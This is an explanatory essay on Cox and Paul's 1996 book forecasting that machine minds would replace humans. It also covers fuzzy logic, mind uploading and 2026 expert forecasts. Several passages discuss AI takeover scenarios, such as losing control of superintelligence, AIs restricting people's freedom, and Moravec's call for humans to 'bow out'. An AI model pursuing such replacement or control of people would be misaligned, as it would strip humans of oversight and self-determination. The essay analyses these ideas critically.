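# Earl Cox and "Beyond Humanity": a 1996 forecast that machine minds would succeed humans

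## Who is Earl Cox, and how did the book come about?

Earl D. Cox is an American software developer who has written several practical books on fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. In 1996 he and Gregory S. Paul, a dinosaur researcher and illustrator, published *Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds*. They forecast that machine intelligence would replace human intelligence, probably within the lifetime of many people then alive, and that people might survive the change by moving their minds into machines.

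Nearly everything on record about Cox's life comes from Cox himself or from companies that were selling his books, so the source of each claim matters.

### A career in software

In *Earl Cox*, an undated profile on the self-publishing site Blurb, Cox introduces himself first as a seventy-year-old classical philologist with a keen interest in early urban metaphors in Homeric Greek. He then writes that since 1972 he has been the founder and president of three companies that apply machine intelligence to optimization problems and models of behavior. He also says he was a captain in the Army Corps of Engineers, has written columns for technology magazines, and collects nineteenth-century microscopes. Cox is the only source for the 1972 date, the number of companies and his army rank.

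Two of the companies are known by name, Metus Systems and Scianta Intelligence. In April 1992 Cox signed a magazine article as chief executive of Metus Systems in White Plains, New York. Four years later his publisher, Charles River Media, described him as founder and president of the Metus Systems Group in a press release, which Enigl (1996), in *Reverse Engineering of God*, forwarded to an email list the day it came out. Metus made software, and Cox (1998), in *The Fuzzy Systems Handbook*, included its basic modeling program and source code on a CD-ROM. Cox was founder and president of Scianta Intelligence by 2005, according to the publisher's biography printed with Cox (2005), *Fuzzy Modeling and Genetic Algorithms for Data Mining and Exploration*.

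The names of his consulting clients, American Express, Motorola and the Federal Aviation Administration, also come from the 1996 press release. The publicist placed all three among the Fortune 500, although the FAA is a government agency, not a company. There is no description of what Cox did for any of them.

### What fuzzy logic is

In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false. That works badly for words like "tall", since no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed in the 1960s, allows for in-between cases. In Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan defined it as a generalization of standard logic in which a concept can have any degree of truth from 0.0 to 1.0. His example was that "President Clinton is tall" might be true to degree 0.9.

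If a man is "tall" to degree 0.7 and "heavy" to degree 0.4, the usual rule for "and" takes the lower value, so he is "tall and heavy" to degree min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4. The rule for "or" takes the higher value, 0.7, and "not" subtracts from 1, so he is "not tall" to degree 0.3. When every degree is exactly 0 or 1, these rules give the same answers as ordinary logic. Degrees between 0 and 1 can give odd results. For example, the man is "tall and not tall" to degree 0.3, a combination that is always false in ordinary logic.

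People often mistake these degrees for probabilities. A reviewer in *Short works* (1996), writing about a popular book by the fuzzy-logic theorist Bart Kosko, explained the difference with the example of a person who is 70% tall. A more careful measurement would not settle whether that person is "really" tall, because the word "tall" is vague even when the height is known exactly. The arithmetic also differs. Two independent events with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 will both happen with probability 0.28, not the 0.4 that fuzzy logic gives by taking the smaller value.

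Cox made the same case to working engineers. In *The Seven Noble Truths Of Fuzzy Logic*, an article for the magazine *Computer Design*, Cox (1992) began with the complaint that fuzzy systems must give fuzzy answers. He responded using the example of middle age. If middle age starts sharply at 35, someone two or three days short of that birthday is not middle-aged at all. In a fuzzy set, the same person is already partly a member, and membership rises with age until it is complete at 40. But the set itself is exact, because each age has a definite degree of membership, such as 82% at 35.

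A fuzzy program uses such sets in rules. Cox's sample rule is that if age is middle-aged, then weight is usually quite heavy. Given an age of 35, the program calculates that it is middle-aged to degree 0.82 and applies the conclusion about weight to a matching degree. Other rules, about height for example, would add their own conclusions. The program then merges the overlapping conclusions and reduces them to a single estimate, a step engineers call defuzzification. An expert can sketch the sets by hand and adjust them after a trial run.

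Cox wrote that fuzzy systems routinely needed ten to a hundred times fewer rules than conventional expert systems, because each rule covers a whole region of cases. He was a vendor, so the figure is probably high. He was also generous in crediting Heraclitus, whose work survives only in fragments, with a rudimentary many-valued logic two centuries before Aristotle. This is the only place in the article where his background in classics shows.

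The tone was defensive because fuzzy logic had plenty of opponents in these years. According to *Short works*, Kosko railed against a Western scientific establishment that dismissed it. In 1994 the journal *IEEE Expert* devoted 47 pages to the dispute, with more than twenty researchers, including Zadeh, contributing to *The paradoxical success of fuzzy logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). As the title indicates, the method was succeeding, and the dispute was over why. Cox, who had products to build, mostly stayed on the practical side of it.

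### The technical books

His first book on the subject, *The Fuzzy Systems Handbook*, came out in February 1994. It is a manual for programmers, and the first edition included a diskette with all the examples in C++. Zadeh wrote the foreword, and the case studies included fraud detection, managed health care and metallurgical analysis. A reviewer for *Byte* magazine called it excellent and recommended it to readers who wanted to put theory into practice. Another, in *Control Engineering Practice*, found it "a very impressive computer-oriented guide". Both quotations come from the publisher's page for the second edition, where a publisher would choose favorable reviews. Still, the publications are real trade and engineering titles, and the reviewers praise specific features, namely the working code and the explanation of how to use it. The second edition, published in October 1998, ran to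 750 pages.

In *Fuzzy Logic for Business and Industry*, Cox (1995) turned from methods to cases. The 600-page book covers just-in-time inventory, the analysis of company acquisitions, drug dosage and the safety of investment portfolios, and it came with two disks of code. Separate chapters cover searching databases with fuzzy terms and extracting rules from data. Kosko contributed a mathematical appendix and, according to a library record for Cox, the foreword, so both of the best-known names in the field had now contributed to Cox's books. Taber (1997) reviewed the book across three pages of the applied-mathematics journal *SIAM Review* in March 1997.

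The 2005 book, at 540 pages, adds genetic algorithms, which are programs that generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones, and recombine and alter them over many rounds. The process loosely resembles natural selection, but the programmer sets the goal in advance. Cox used genetic algorithms to tune fuzzy models and, in a long worked example, to build a complex scheduling system.

Patents probably extend Cox's record by another two decades. The page *Earl D. Cox* on the patent site Trea lists twelve patents granted between July 2015 and July 2024 to an inventor of that name in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The companies listed are Scianta Analytics, Splunk and Blue Voyant, and all twelve patents also name Michael E. Cormier. The page doesn't connect this inventor to the handbooks, and the Blurb profile places Cox in California. But they are very likely the same person, because Scianta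 is an unusual name, one of the applications concerns defuzzification, and several of the patents deal with database queries in qualitative terms, a subject Cox had written chapters on in both 1995 and 2005.

His later opinions on AI are harder to determine. The publisher's 2005 biography calls him a futurist concerned with "the redefinition of the machine mind" and with how interconnected virtual worlds would affect society and business. It also mentions his talks and writings on "Emergent Intelligence" and on information entropy in mind and machine. These topics don't show whether Cox still held to the 1996 forecast. His Blurb profile is a little more informative. In it he refers to "several books" but names only *Beyond Humanity*, which he calls award-winning, and not the handbooks that made his reputation.

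### Gregory Paul

Cox's co-author, Gregory Paul, came from a different field. Born in 1954, Paul is a freelance researcher, author and illustrator without a formal degree in paleontology. He worked informally with the paleontologist Robert Bakker at Johns Hopkins University from 1977 to 1984, and published *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World* in 1988. *Gregory Paul*, a short biography on Edge, emphasizes his research on theropods, the mostly meat-eating group that includes *Tyrannosaurus*, and his drawings of skeletons and living animals. It also notes his on-screen credit as dinosaur specialist on *Jurassic Park*.

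Paul was among the first professional artists to draw dinosaurs as active, warm-blooded animals, and the small ones with feathers. Scientific American's *Greg Paul's Dinosaurs* reports that some paleontologists condemned the feathers as wholly unscientific, but fossils later confirmed his view. By the time the article appeared, many artists were working in a recognizably "Paulian" style. He has since written on religion and society, and on whether the deaths of children are compatible with a good God. His interest in religion was already visible in 1996, when the publisher of *Beyond Humanity* promised an "often irreverent" look at the future of religion.

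### How the book reached print

There is no record of how Cox, a fuzzy-logic consultant, and Paul, a dinosaur illustrator, came to write a book together. In the release that Enigl forwarded, Charles River Media says only that the two "team up". The publisher advertised the combined knowledge of an evolutionary biologist and a computer scientist, but no source attributes the chapters on evolution to Paul and those on computing to Cox. The opening chapter is written as "we", and Paul's name comes first on the book.

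The choice of publisher is a small clue that Cox may have taken the project there himself. Charles River Media had published his *Fuzzy Logic for Business and Industry* in October 1995, a year before *Beyond Humanity*, while Paul's dinosaur book had been with Simon & Schuster. The publisher knew Cox as a writer of manuals, and it changed how it described him for the new book. In the sales text for the 1995 book, it had called him the foremost authority on the applications of fuzzy logic. In the 1996 release it called him an international authority on the applications of artificial intelligence, and in the blurb for *Beyond Humanity* an "artificial intelligence guru".

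Charles River Media of Rockland, Massachusetts, published *Beyond Humanity* in 1996 at $20.95. Library catalogues list it at 487 pages, with an eleven-page bibliography, and classify it under artificial intelligence. The publisher asked bookshops to shelve it under general science, general computing, religion and AI, which shows how hard it was to categorize.

Sources differ on the book's publication details. A bookseller's listing for Charles River Media gives a 300-page paperback published on 1 October 1996, though the page count looks like an estimate from before printing. The press release of 12 November described the book as available in most bookstores, so 1996 is a safe publication year. Another catalogue lists it as a 1997 hardcover by Paul and Cox, and classifies it as a novel in one line and as non-fiction in another. The ISBN is the same in each case, and the later date does not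 indicate a second edition.

Readers who knew Cox from his columns and manuals must have found the change in tone considerable. The last of his seven truths in 1992 was that fuzzy logic is not the "Magic Bullet" for all of AI's current problems. He did call it a powerful tool, and listed jobs he had used it for, including product pricing, sales forecasting and detecting fraud by health-care providers. Four and a half years later, in the first chapter of *Beyond Humanity*, he and Paul announced "the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life itself".

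Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible. In 1992 Cox was judging one technique as it was then sold. The 1996 claim covers a whole century and depends on computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology advancing together. Fuzzy logic, Cox's area of expertise, is not one of the three. His experience with pricing models and fraud detection therefore supports the forecast less than the publisher's billing implied, and Paul and Cox had to argue for it on other grounds.

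## Why did Paul and Cox expect machines to replace humans?

Paul and Cox argued mainly from evolution. They thought that technology was now driving evolution much faster than genes could, and that the machines it produced would take people's place on Earth. This account rests on the publisher's announcement of November 1996, which Enigl forwarded, and on passages that the critic Charles Rubin quoted in 2003 in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis. Rubin also outlined the replacement argument that several writers of the period made. His outline helps connect the steps, though Paul and Cox may not have held every part of it in that form.

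### From evolution to cyber-evolution

The argument starts from the idea that evolution extends far beyond living things. In its description of the book, Charles River Media credited Darwin with realizing that "evolutionary change is the driving force in our universe". In Rubin's outline, organized systems have evolved ever faster since the Big Bang, with animals and human intelligence among the recent products, and computing power has followed a similar curve since the first mechanical calculators. If that is right, the human brain is one stage in a long series, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be the last.

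In Darwin's theory, natural selection favors whatever traits leave more descendants in a given place, and intelligence often isn't one of them. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without brains, and some cave fish have lost their eyes. Paul almost certainly knew this, since he spent his career studying dinosaurs, which dominated the land for over a hundred million years without developing technology. But the forecast only requires that technology, now that it exists, improves faster than bodies do, which can be true even if evolution has no general tendency toward intelligence.

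Paul and Cox called this cyber-evolution, meaning evolution driven by technology instead of genes and ending in minds better than ours. According to the publisher, Darwin had failed to appreciate how fundamentally, and how soon, science and technology would change human minds. Technology can indeed change faster than genes. A useful mutation arises by chance and spreads only as its carriers have children, so in humans it takes decades to pass through each generation. An engineer can aim at an improvement, borrow it from an unrelated machine and copy it into a million others. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same point in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where he expected intelligent machinery to escape "the slow pace of human learning and even slower biological evolution".

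Computers also speed up their own development. Lombardo (2023) points out in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* that engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. This feedback doesn't by itself produce a rival to humanity, because as long as people choose which machines to build, they select for usefulness to people. The genetic algorithms in Cox's later book work the same way, since the programmer sets the goal. Machines would displace their makers only if the machines started pursuing goals of their own or the makers were competing so hard that none of them would risk stopping.

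### A mind made of matter

In their first chapter, Paul and Cox argued that machines could have minds. They wrote that thinking is "exclusively natural and physical in origin and nature", that its workings are ultimately knowable, and that people can replicate them. Their forecast depended on this claim, because if machines could not have minds, evolution could keep improving them forever without producing one.

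Those are three separate claims, and the first doesn't guarantee the other two. The weather is entirely physical, yet nobody can forecast next month's rain to the hour. A brain might likewise be physical but too intricate for anyone to work out in full. The word "ultimately" leaves time to overcome this difficulty, but it is hard to reconcile with a dated forecast.

Rubin outlines two routes from a physical brain to a thinking machine. In one, computers become so capable that their responses are indistinguishable from a person's, which would give us the same evidence that they are conscious as we have for other people. In the other, researchers map the brain synapse by synapse and reproduce its circuits in hardware and software. Paul and Cox needed the second route for the immortality they promised, but the first would be enough for machines to replace humans.

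Some critics deny that either route would produce a mind. Lombardo cites Roger Penrose and Michael Zey, who argue that consciousness involves processes no computer can carry out. Lombardo replies that if the brain, a physical system, produces consciousness, someone could in principle build another physical system that does the same. This reply fits Paul and Cox's premise, which was that the mind is physical, not that it is a computer program. A machine with no inner experience could still outperform people at every job, so consciousness matters much less to whether machines could replace humans than to whether anyone should be glad if they did.

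### Three technologies and one calculation

The first chapter named computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) as the fields that would combine. Judging from Rubin's outline, computing would provide the capacity for the new minds, neuroscience would provide their design, and nanotechnology would let them rebuild the world atom by atom. Needing all three is a weakness in the forecast, because the slowest field sets the pace, and even a decade of rapid progress in chips would not speed up the study of synapses.

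Even so, the announcement included a time frame for the replacement of human intelligence, which would "probably occur within the lifespan of many who are alive today". This is a long window, since someone born in 1996 who lives to 85 will die in 2081.

Neither the announcement nor Rubin's quotations include any arithmetic behind the date. The standard method at the time was to estimate the brain's computing power and project when computers would match it. To illustrate this with figures that are not Paul and Cox's, suppose an ordinary computer in 1996 performed 10^8 (a hundred million) operations a second. According to an essay on mind transfer at The Anarchist Library, Moravec estimated in 1988 that 10^13 operations a second, with ten trillion words of memory, would be enough to run a human mind. He expected such machines to be affordable in 2030.

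The gap is 10^13 / 10^8 = 10^5, a factor of 100,000. Closing it takes roughly 17 doublings, since log₂(10^5) is about 16.6. At 18 months each, they would take about 25 years, until 2021.

The answer depends on two guesses, the power of the brain and the pace of doubling. Moravec later raised his estimate to 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which is 10^14 a second, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed 20 million billion calculations a second. Both figures are in Lombardo, who also gives the doubling time as about two years instead of 18 months. Starting from 10^8 in 1996 each time, the dates come out like this:

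| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | Doublings needed | Date at 18 months each | Date at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 16.6 | 2021 | 2029 |
| Moravec, later | 10^14 | 19.9 | 2026 | 2036 |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 27.6 | 2037 | 2051 |

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is two thousand times the one Moravec used in 1988, yet at the faster doubling rate this delays the date by only 16 years. The method was so persuasive because even a huge error about the brain shifts the date by only a couple of decades, provided that computing power keeps doubling steadily. Every date in the table falls within the lifetime of many people alive in 1996.

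A bigger problem is that a computer as fast as a brain isn't a mind. The Anarchist Library essay credits the writer Dave Ross with the observation that, given enough memory, an intelligent program could run on even the simplest computer, only more slowly. A faster computer would therefore make such a program think faster, but programmers would still have to work out how to write it. Ross thought intelligence depended more on complexity, the interaction of a great many parts, which is probably true but gives programmers little guidance.

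The history of computing supports the view that processing power alone does not produce a mind. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at about 3% of the brain's processing power. Yet it had nothing like 3% of a person's abilities. Lombardo notes that it could not avoid danger, look for food or even move the chess pieces. By his figures, the fastest computer in the early 2000s performed 12 trillion calculations a second. It did not develop a mind, although that speed exceeded Moravec's 1988 estimate for a whole human mind.

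Software and knowledge were missing. Cox knew this problem from his own work, because the fuzzy systems he sold contained rules and sets that somebody had to get from an expert and adjust by hand, and faster hardware would not produce those rules.

### Crowded out

The last step in Paul and Cox's argument is that machines would outcompete people. In a passage that Rubin quotes at the head of his essay, they predicted that people would find their place on Earth "crowded out by a better and more competitive organism". They added that this would end humanity only as a biological form of life, because they expected people to carry on inside machines.

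The language comes from ecology, where the better competitor tends to push out another species that depends on the same limited resources, even without hostility. Machines would compete with humans for resources such as paid work, property, energy and land rather than food. The Anarchist Library essay gives one account of how this might happen. Minds running on fast computers could do a month of research in a lunch break and would never need to sleep, so wealth and authority would gradually move to them. Artificial intelligences with no human past would then outdo even those minds, and fierce economic competition might lead even AIs that wished people no harm to restrict people's freedom of movement.

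Lombardo describes the futurist Gregory Stock's view that humans and technology are growing into a single collaborative system rather than becoming rivals. If so, fears of a machine overthrow are misplaced. But this argument depends on humans and machines needing each other. If machines could design, repair and power themselves, people would have less to contribute, and Stock's optimism would be harder to defend.

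### Possible, inevitable, good

This kind of writing conflates three claims: that machines can replace humans, that they must, and that it would be good if they did.

Rubin hardly contests that machines could replace humans. He thinks nearly every element of the story is questionable, but that anyone who relies on a technical reason why it will fail is assuming that human ingenuity has certain limits, and nobody knows those limits in advance. That seems right, and his argument has held up better than most technical objections from 2003.

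Rubin attacks the claim of necessity. He writes that nothing in evolutionary theory suggests that we have "any obligation to commit suicide". Natural selection describes what happens to populations and does not oblige them to do anything. A species that helped to build its own successor would be acting against the only interest that selection can be said to favor. Rubin asks why a species should develop the power to guide evolution if that power does it no good. He also points to Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon*, whose inhabitants see where their machines are heading and destroy most of them.

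This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people have a duty to make way, but a weaker one to the competitive argument that if we don't build these machines, others will. Suppose two countries would both prefer a world without superhuman machines, but each would hate to be the only one without them. Then each has a reason to build them whatever the other does, even if neither believes it has a duty to evolution, and both end up in a world neither wanted. Rubin calls such arguments "obviously thin", but later in the same essay he lists commercial, military, medical and intellectual incentives that will drive the work forward, and admits that there is no natural stopping point for making computers more capable.

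The competitive argument doesn't prove that machines must replace humans. Restraint by one country or company wouldn't prevent it, but an agreement among all of them might. A more defensible claim is that replacement becomes likely if the machines are possible and their builders fail to coordinate. That is a political forecast, and Paul, a dinosaur researcher, and Cox, a software developer, had no special authority on it.

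Paul and Cox gave a blunt reason for welcoming replacement: "First we suffer, then we die." Ending suffering and death would be a large benefit, provided that people really do survive as machines. Moravec went further. The Globe and Mail quoted him in 1999 as saying that we should give our intelligent machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". There is no sign that Paul and Cox put it that way. Their phrase "better and more competitive" joins two different things. Rats are more competitive than the island birds whose eggs they eat, but few people would call the result an improvement. Rubin makes the related point that what the machines consider good may have nothing to do with what people do.

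There is no record of Paul and Cox proposing a way to keep the machines under control. The announcement's list of what the book offers includes the effects of robotics on society, human minds mingling in computer networks and the future of religion, but not control. Rubin, who had every reason to discuss such a proposal, mentions none. This is thin evidence about a book of 487 pages, and it doesn't rule out a proposal there.

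### The forecast in late 2026

Thirty years later, the forecast has neither come true nor failed. The youngest people alive in 1996 are now thirty, so most of the period it covers is still ahead.

AI systems now beat people on a long and growing list of tests, but they do less well at ordinary jobs. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye suggest that standard tests make models look more capable because test designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with older ones instead of with people, and because developers sometimes train their models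 for the test.

In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. These systems are not yet good enough for the job, but that may soon change. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. According to Hong and colleagues, he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

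AI has taken a different route from the one Paul and Cox expected. Today's leading models come from growing computing power and training on enormous amounts of human writing and other data. Nobody had to map a brain synapse by synapse, and machines that build things atom by atom played no part. Of the three technologies, computing power contributed most, because it gave software a way to acquire knowledge without an expert writing it down rule by rule, which the simple speed calculation had left out.

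Researchers disagree about how soon machines will overtake people altogether, though the range is narrow by the standards of 1996. On November 27, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research itself. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Earlier that month, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of an AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development down.

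Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is more doubtful. He takes self-improving AI seriously, but argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, even very capable machines would enter the economy through years of adaptation, and people would have time to respond.

None of these dates is for the replacement of humanity, since a machine can be better than every expert and still work for people. Whether it would is now the main dispute. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Christiano wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, and he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Patel, introducing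 the debate, argued that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may prove necessary. All three treat the outcome as open to human influence, which is closer to Rubin's position than to the evolutionary necessity he was attacking.

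## How were people supposed to survive as machines?

Paul and Cox expected people to outlive their bodies. They called suffering and death "the great human dilemma", and their answer was to give up the body and keep the mind. According to the announcement Enigl forwarded, they wanted to replicate the mind "for the purposes of personal immortality".

Mind transfer means moving a person's mind from the brain into a machine. To save the person, it has to do more than produce a replica, because even a perfect replica of you might be a second person who remembers your childhood, while you still die. The best-known accounts of how mind transfer would work, and of why the result would still be you, come from Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, not from Paul and Cox.

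### Merged minds and the future of religion

The book opens with a story about how fast life can change, which Leitl (2000) posted to an email list in *interesting book*. A retired teacher from Flatwillow, Montana, remembers a pupil whose parents had traveled 653 miles by stagecoach and covered wagon to settle there. The boy grew up to direct the project for one of the first communication satellites, and both parents were with him at the launch. Paul and Cox call this fast-moving world "a transient dream", a short interlude before people leave their human limits behind. The story is good evidence for the pace of technology, but it doesn't show that people themselves will change, since a satellite only adds to what they can do.

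According to the publisher, the book also described "the ultimate Internet", in which human minds would mingle directly inside computers. That is hard to reconcile with personal immortality. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) imagined people merging selected memories, with each memory labeled by the body it came from, and concluded that in the long run you would remember mostly other people's experiences. If he was right, it is unclear who would be immortal.

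The announcement reached AOL subscribers under the heading "Cybernetics. And the Reverse Engineering of God", and it promised to cover the "theological issues" of mind transfer. Paul and Cox's premise that the mind is wholly physical suggests they believed that no soul survives the body on its own, and that people who want an afterlife have to build one.

The philosopher Eric Steinhart read the book in roughly this way. In *Digital Theology* (2012), he cites Paul and Cox among writers who promise a utopia in which technology, not a figure like Jesus, delivers what Christians hope for in paradise. He considers this a distinct system of belief that could compete with existing religions, though most of its supporters are atheists. He mentions the book only in a list of references, so his essay is little help on what Paul and Cox thought about God or the churches.

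Paul restated the promise without Cox in *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?* (2015). He wrote that disease had killed about half of the roughly 100 billion children ever born, and that people could avoid becoming obsolete by moving from "growth-limited biobrains" into "cyberbrains". He added that other species could benefit too, because the biosphere might recover once billions of human bodies no longer strained it.

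### Two ways to move a mind

In a press release, the publisher wrote vaguely of a time when brains are "down loaded into receptacles". Moravec and Chalmers were more specific.

One way is to scan the brain and run the result on a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a version that destroys the original. Technicians freeze the brain and analyze it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant parts are and how they connect. They load this record into a computer model that also simulates how neurons behave, then start the model. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, offered "the squeamish" a scan of the whole brain at once, without surgery, which would produce a new version of the person while they waited.

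The alternative is to replace the brain piece by piece while its owner stays awake. In Moravec's 1986 version, a robot surgeon measures a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that models it. The surgeon gives both the same signals and checks that they respond alike. The patient then repeatedly presses and releases a button that substitutes the program for the clump. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the clump and moves to the next. When the whole brain has been replaced, the surgeon installs the computer in a new body.

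Chalmers describes a finer-grained version in which a tiny device attaches to a single neuron, learns to simulate its behavior and connections, replaces it, and then moves on to another.

Moravec also suggested a method that needs no surgery and possibly no brain scan. A wearable computer would watch you and listen to you for most of your life, until it could imitate you well enough to fool your friends on the phone, and after your death it would take over your responsibilities. This is the least convincing of his proposals as a form of survival. The computer might learn what you would say by some process unlike your thinking, as an actor can master your habits without becoming you.

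### Two claimants to one life

Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies a man called Dave without harming him. He calls the one with the original brain BioDave and the one running on a computer DigiDave. Both remember being Dave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

But then it is hard to see how destroying the brain could help. The scanner produces DigiDave in the same way whether or not BioDave lives. If DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave survives, he seems to be only a copy when BioDave dies too, in which case the scan has killed Dave.

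Moravec's answer was pattern identity, the view that a person is the pattern of activity in the brain, whatever material carries it. He compared a person to the message "I am not jelly". However many books contain that sentence, he argued, there is only one message, and it survives until the last copy is gone. Copying a person likewise doesn't immediately make two people, but the copies become two people as their experiences diverge. Moravec thinks nobody has died if someone destroys one copy at the moment it is made, but that killing either copy after both have lived for a year is murder.

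This view is consistent but hard for the original to accept, since BioDave would have to agree to be shot an instant after the scan. Moravec dismissed the natural reluctance as an "evolutionary hangover". The comparison with a message is also weak, because a sentence stands for a thought, and printing it a thousand times doesn't reproduce the thinking behind it. Similarly, a copied pattern might only describe a mind.

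Mark Gubrud, a critic of transhumanism (the movement to use technology to take people beyond present human limits), goes further and argues that information doesn't exist apart from the physical things that carry it. He concludes that no "mind" leaves the brain and arrives in the machine. He thinks Moravec uses "pattern" in place of "soul", a word most supporters of mind transfer would be embarrassed to use.

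Steinhart's comparison with a ball helps against this charge, because two balls can have the same shape without anything ghostly passing between them. In reply to the worry about descriptions, Chalmers argues that although a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on how the parts work together and not on what they are made of. If minds are like computers in this respect, an accurate enough copy would think.

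That would give DigiDave a mind, but it wouldn't make him Dave. Chalmers points out that a twin who matched you molecule for molecule would have the same experiences as you, but you would still die if someone killed you. He thinks the best reply for supporters of mind transfer comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On this view, Dave survives copying as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he is strictly identical to neither, and this kind of survival is what matters. This is a better answer than Moravec's because two people who now think different thoughts don't have to count as one, though it doesn't settle which of them owns Dave's house.

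Philosophers disagree about such cases. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% thought or leaned toward thinking that a person would survive a teleporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, and 31% thought the person would die. But when David Bourget and Chalmers asked about mind uploading in their 2020 survey, about twice as many respondents chose death as survival.

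### Why gradual replacement seems safer

To illustrate gradual replacement, David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. There seems to be only one of him throughout, and it is hard to believe that any one operation kills him. If none does, he is still there after 100 months, when no brain tissue remains. Anyone who disagrees can be asked to consider smaller and smaller steps, until they have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

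They could instead say that Dave dies gradually, as a heap of sand disappears grain by grain. Chalmers admits this is possible, but the matter in our brains also changes over the years, so the same reasoning might mean that we gradually die in the course of ordinary life.

Chalmers makes a similar argument about consciousness. Because each new part does the old part's job, Dave goes on behaving normally and insisting that nothing has changed. If his experience were fading, he would be badly mistaken about his own mind. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single tiny part would have ended it. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the machine would probably be conscious.

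Gubrud gives little weight to the fact that the patient feels no change, because someone killed instantly by a bomb doesn't notice anything either. This is a fair objection to Moravec's button, since a program that sends out exactly the right signals will make the patient report that all is well, whether or not the patient is still there.

The slow method may also only hide the second claimant to the person's identity. In Moravec's 1989 version, the old tissue keeps receiving signals and reacting to them after the program takes over, but the rest of the brain ignores its output, and the surgeon then cuts it out. If the surgeon left all of it in place, the original brain would still be reacting to the world at the end but could not control the body, while a machine claimed to be the same person. Gradual replacement is easier to accept partly because it destroys the original brain a little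 at a time.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement of the brain, and calls it the safest method. He would hesitate to undergo a destructive scan. But he finds it hard to say why replacing the brain over several seconds would preserve a person if replacing it all at once would not.

### Would the survivor still want what you wanted?

Rubin's main objection in The New Atlantis is that the self would change greatly after the transfer. It would think far faster, never forget anything, sense the world differently, and develop other talents and interests. The closest comparison he can find is between adults and the babies they once were. He has only other people's word that the baby in a photograph is him, and he suspects that moving to a machine would mean the death of the self. Like Gubrud, he argues mainly against Moravec. He quotes Paul and Cox only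 for their prediction and their slogan.

Moravec's 1989 account supports Rubin's description. In it, a mind running a thousand times faster would live through most of a century in a month. It would first have to change its own program to get bored less easily, then enlarge its memory to hold everything.

Chalmers offers the best reply. He thinks the original person survives if the changes come one at a time and each new stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Rubin's comparison with babies actually helps this reply, because few parents believe that their baby died by growing up.

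Still, Rubin is right that this kind of survival may not be what people hoped for. He quotes Moravec's admission that mind transfer is only a "temporary defense" against the worst of death. Competition would force immortals to keep replacing parts of themselves, until their old memories and interests ended up, at best, in "a dusty archive". Paul and Cox expected machines to outcompete biological people, and the same competition would presumably threaten people who had become machines.

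Bess raises a related objection about the body in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*. He compares a snapshot of brain activity to a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. That seems too pessimistic about a scan of the brain's structure, since the connections between neurons hold traces of years of learning. His other argument is harder to answer. A machine that kept human hunger, pain, forgetfulness and quarrels would be a person but not much of an improvement, while a machine without them would no longer be recognizably human. Some middle ground exists, since people take painkillers and remain themselves, but Paul and Cox promised much larger changes.

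### How far brain mapping has come

Brain mapping has advanced greatly since 1996, but it is still far from human scale. In October 2024, Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain in *Nature*, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. In April 2025, also in *Nature*, the MICrONS Consortium described a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

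Both teams cut preserved tissue into thin slices and photographed them with electron microscopes, so their method resembles the destructive scan that Chalmers describes. The MICrONS researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. They needed both kinds of data because a wiring map shows which neurons connect but not what they do.

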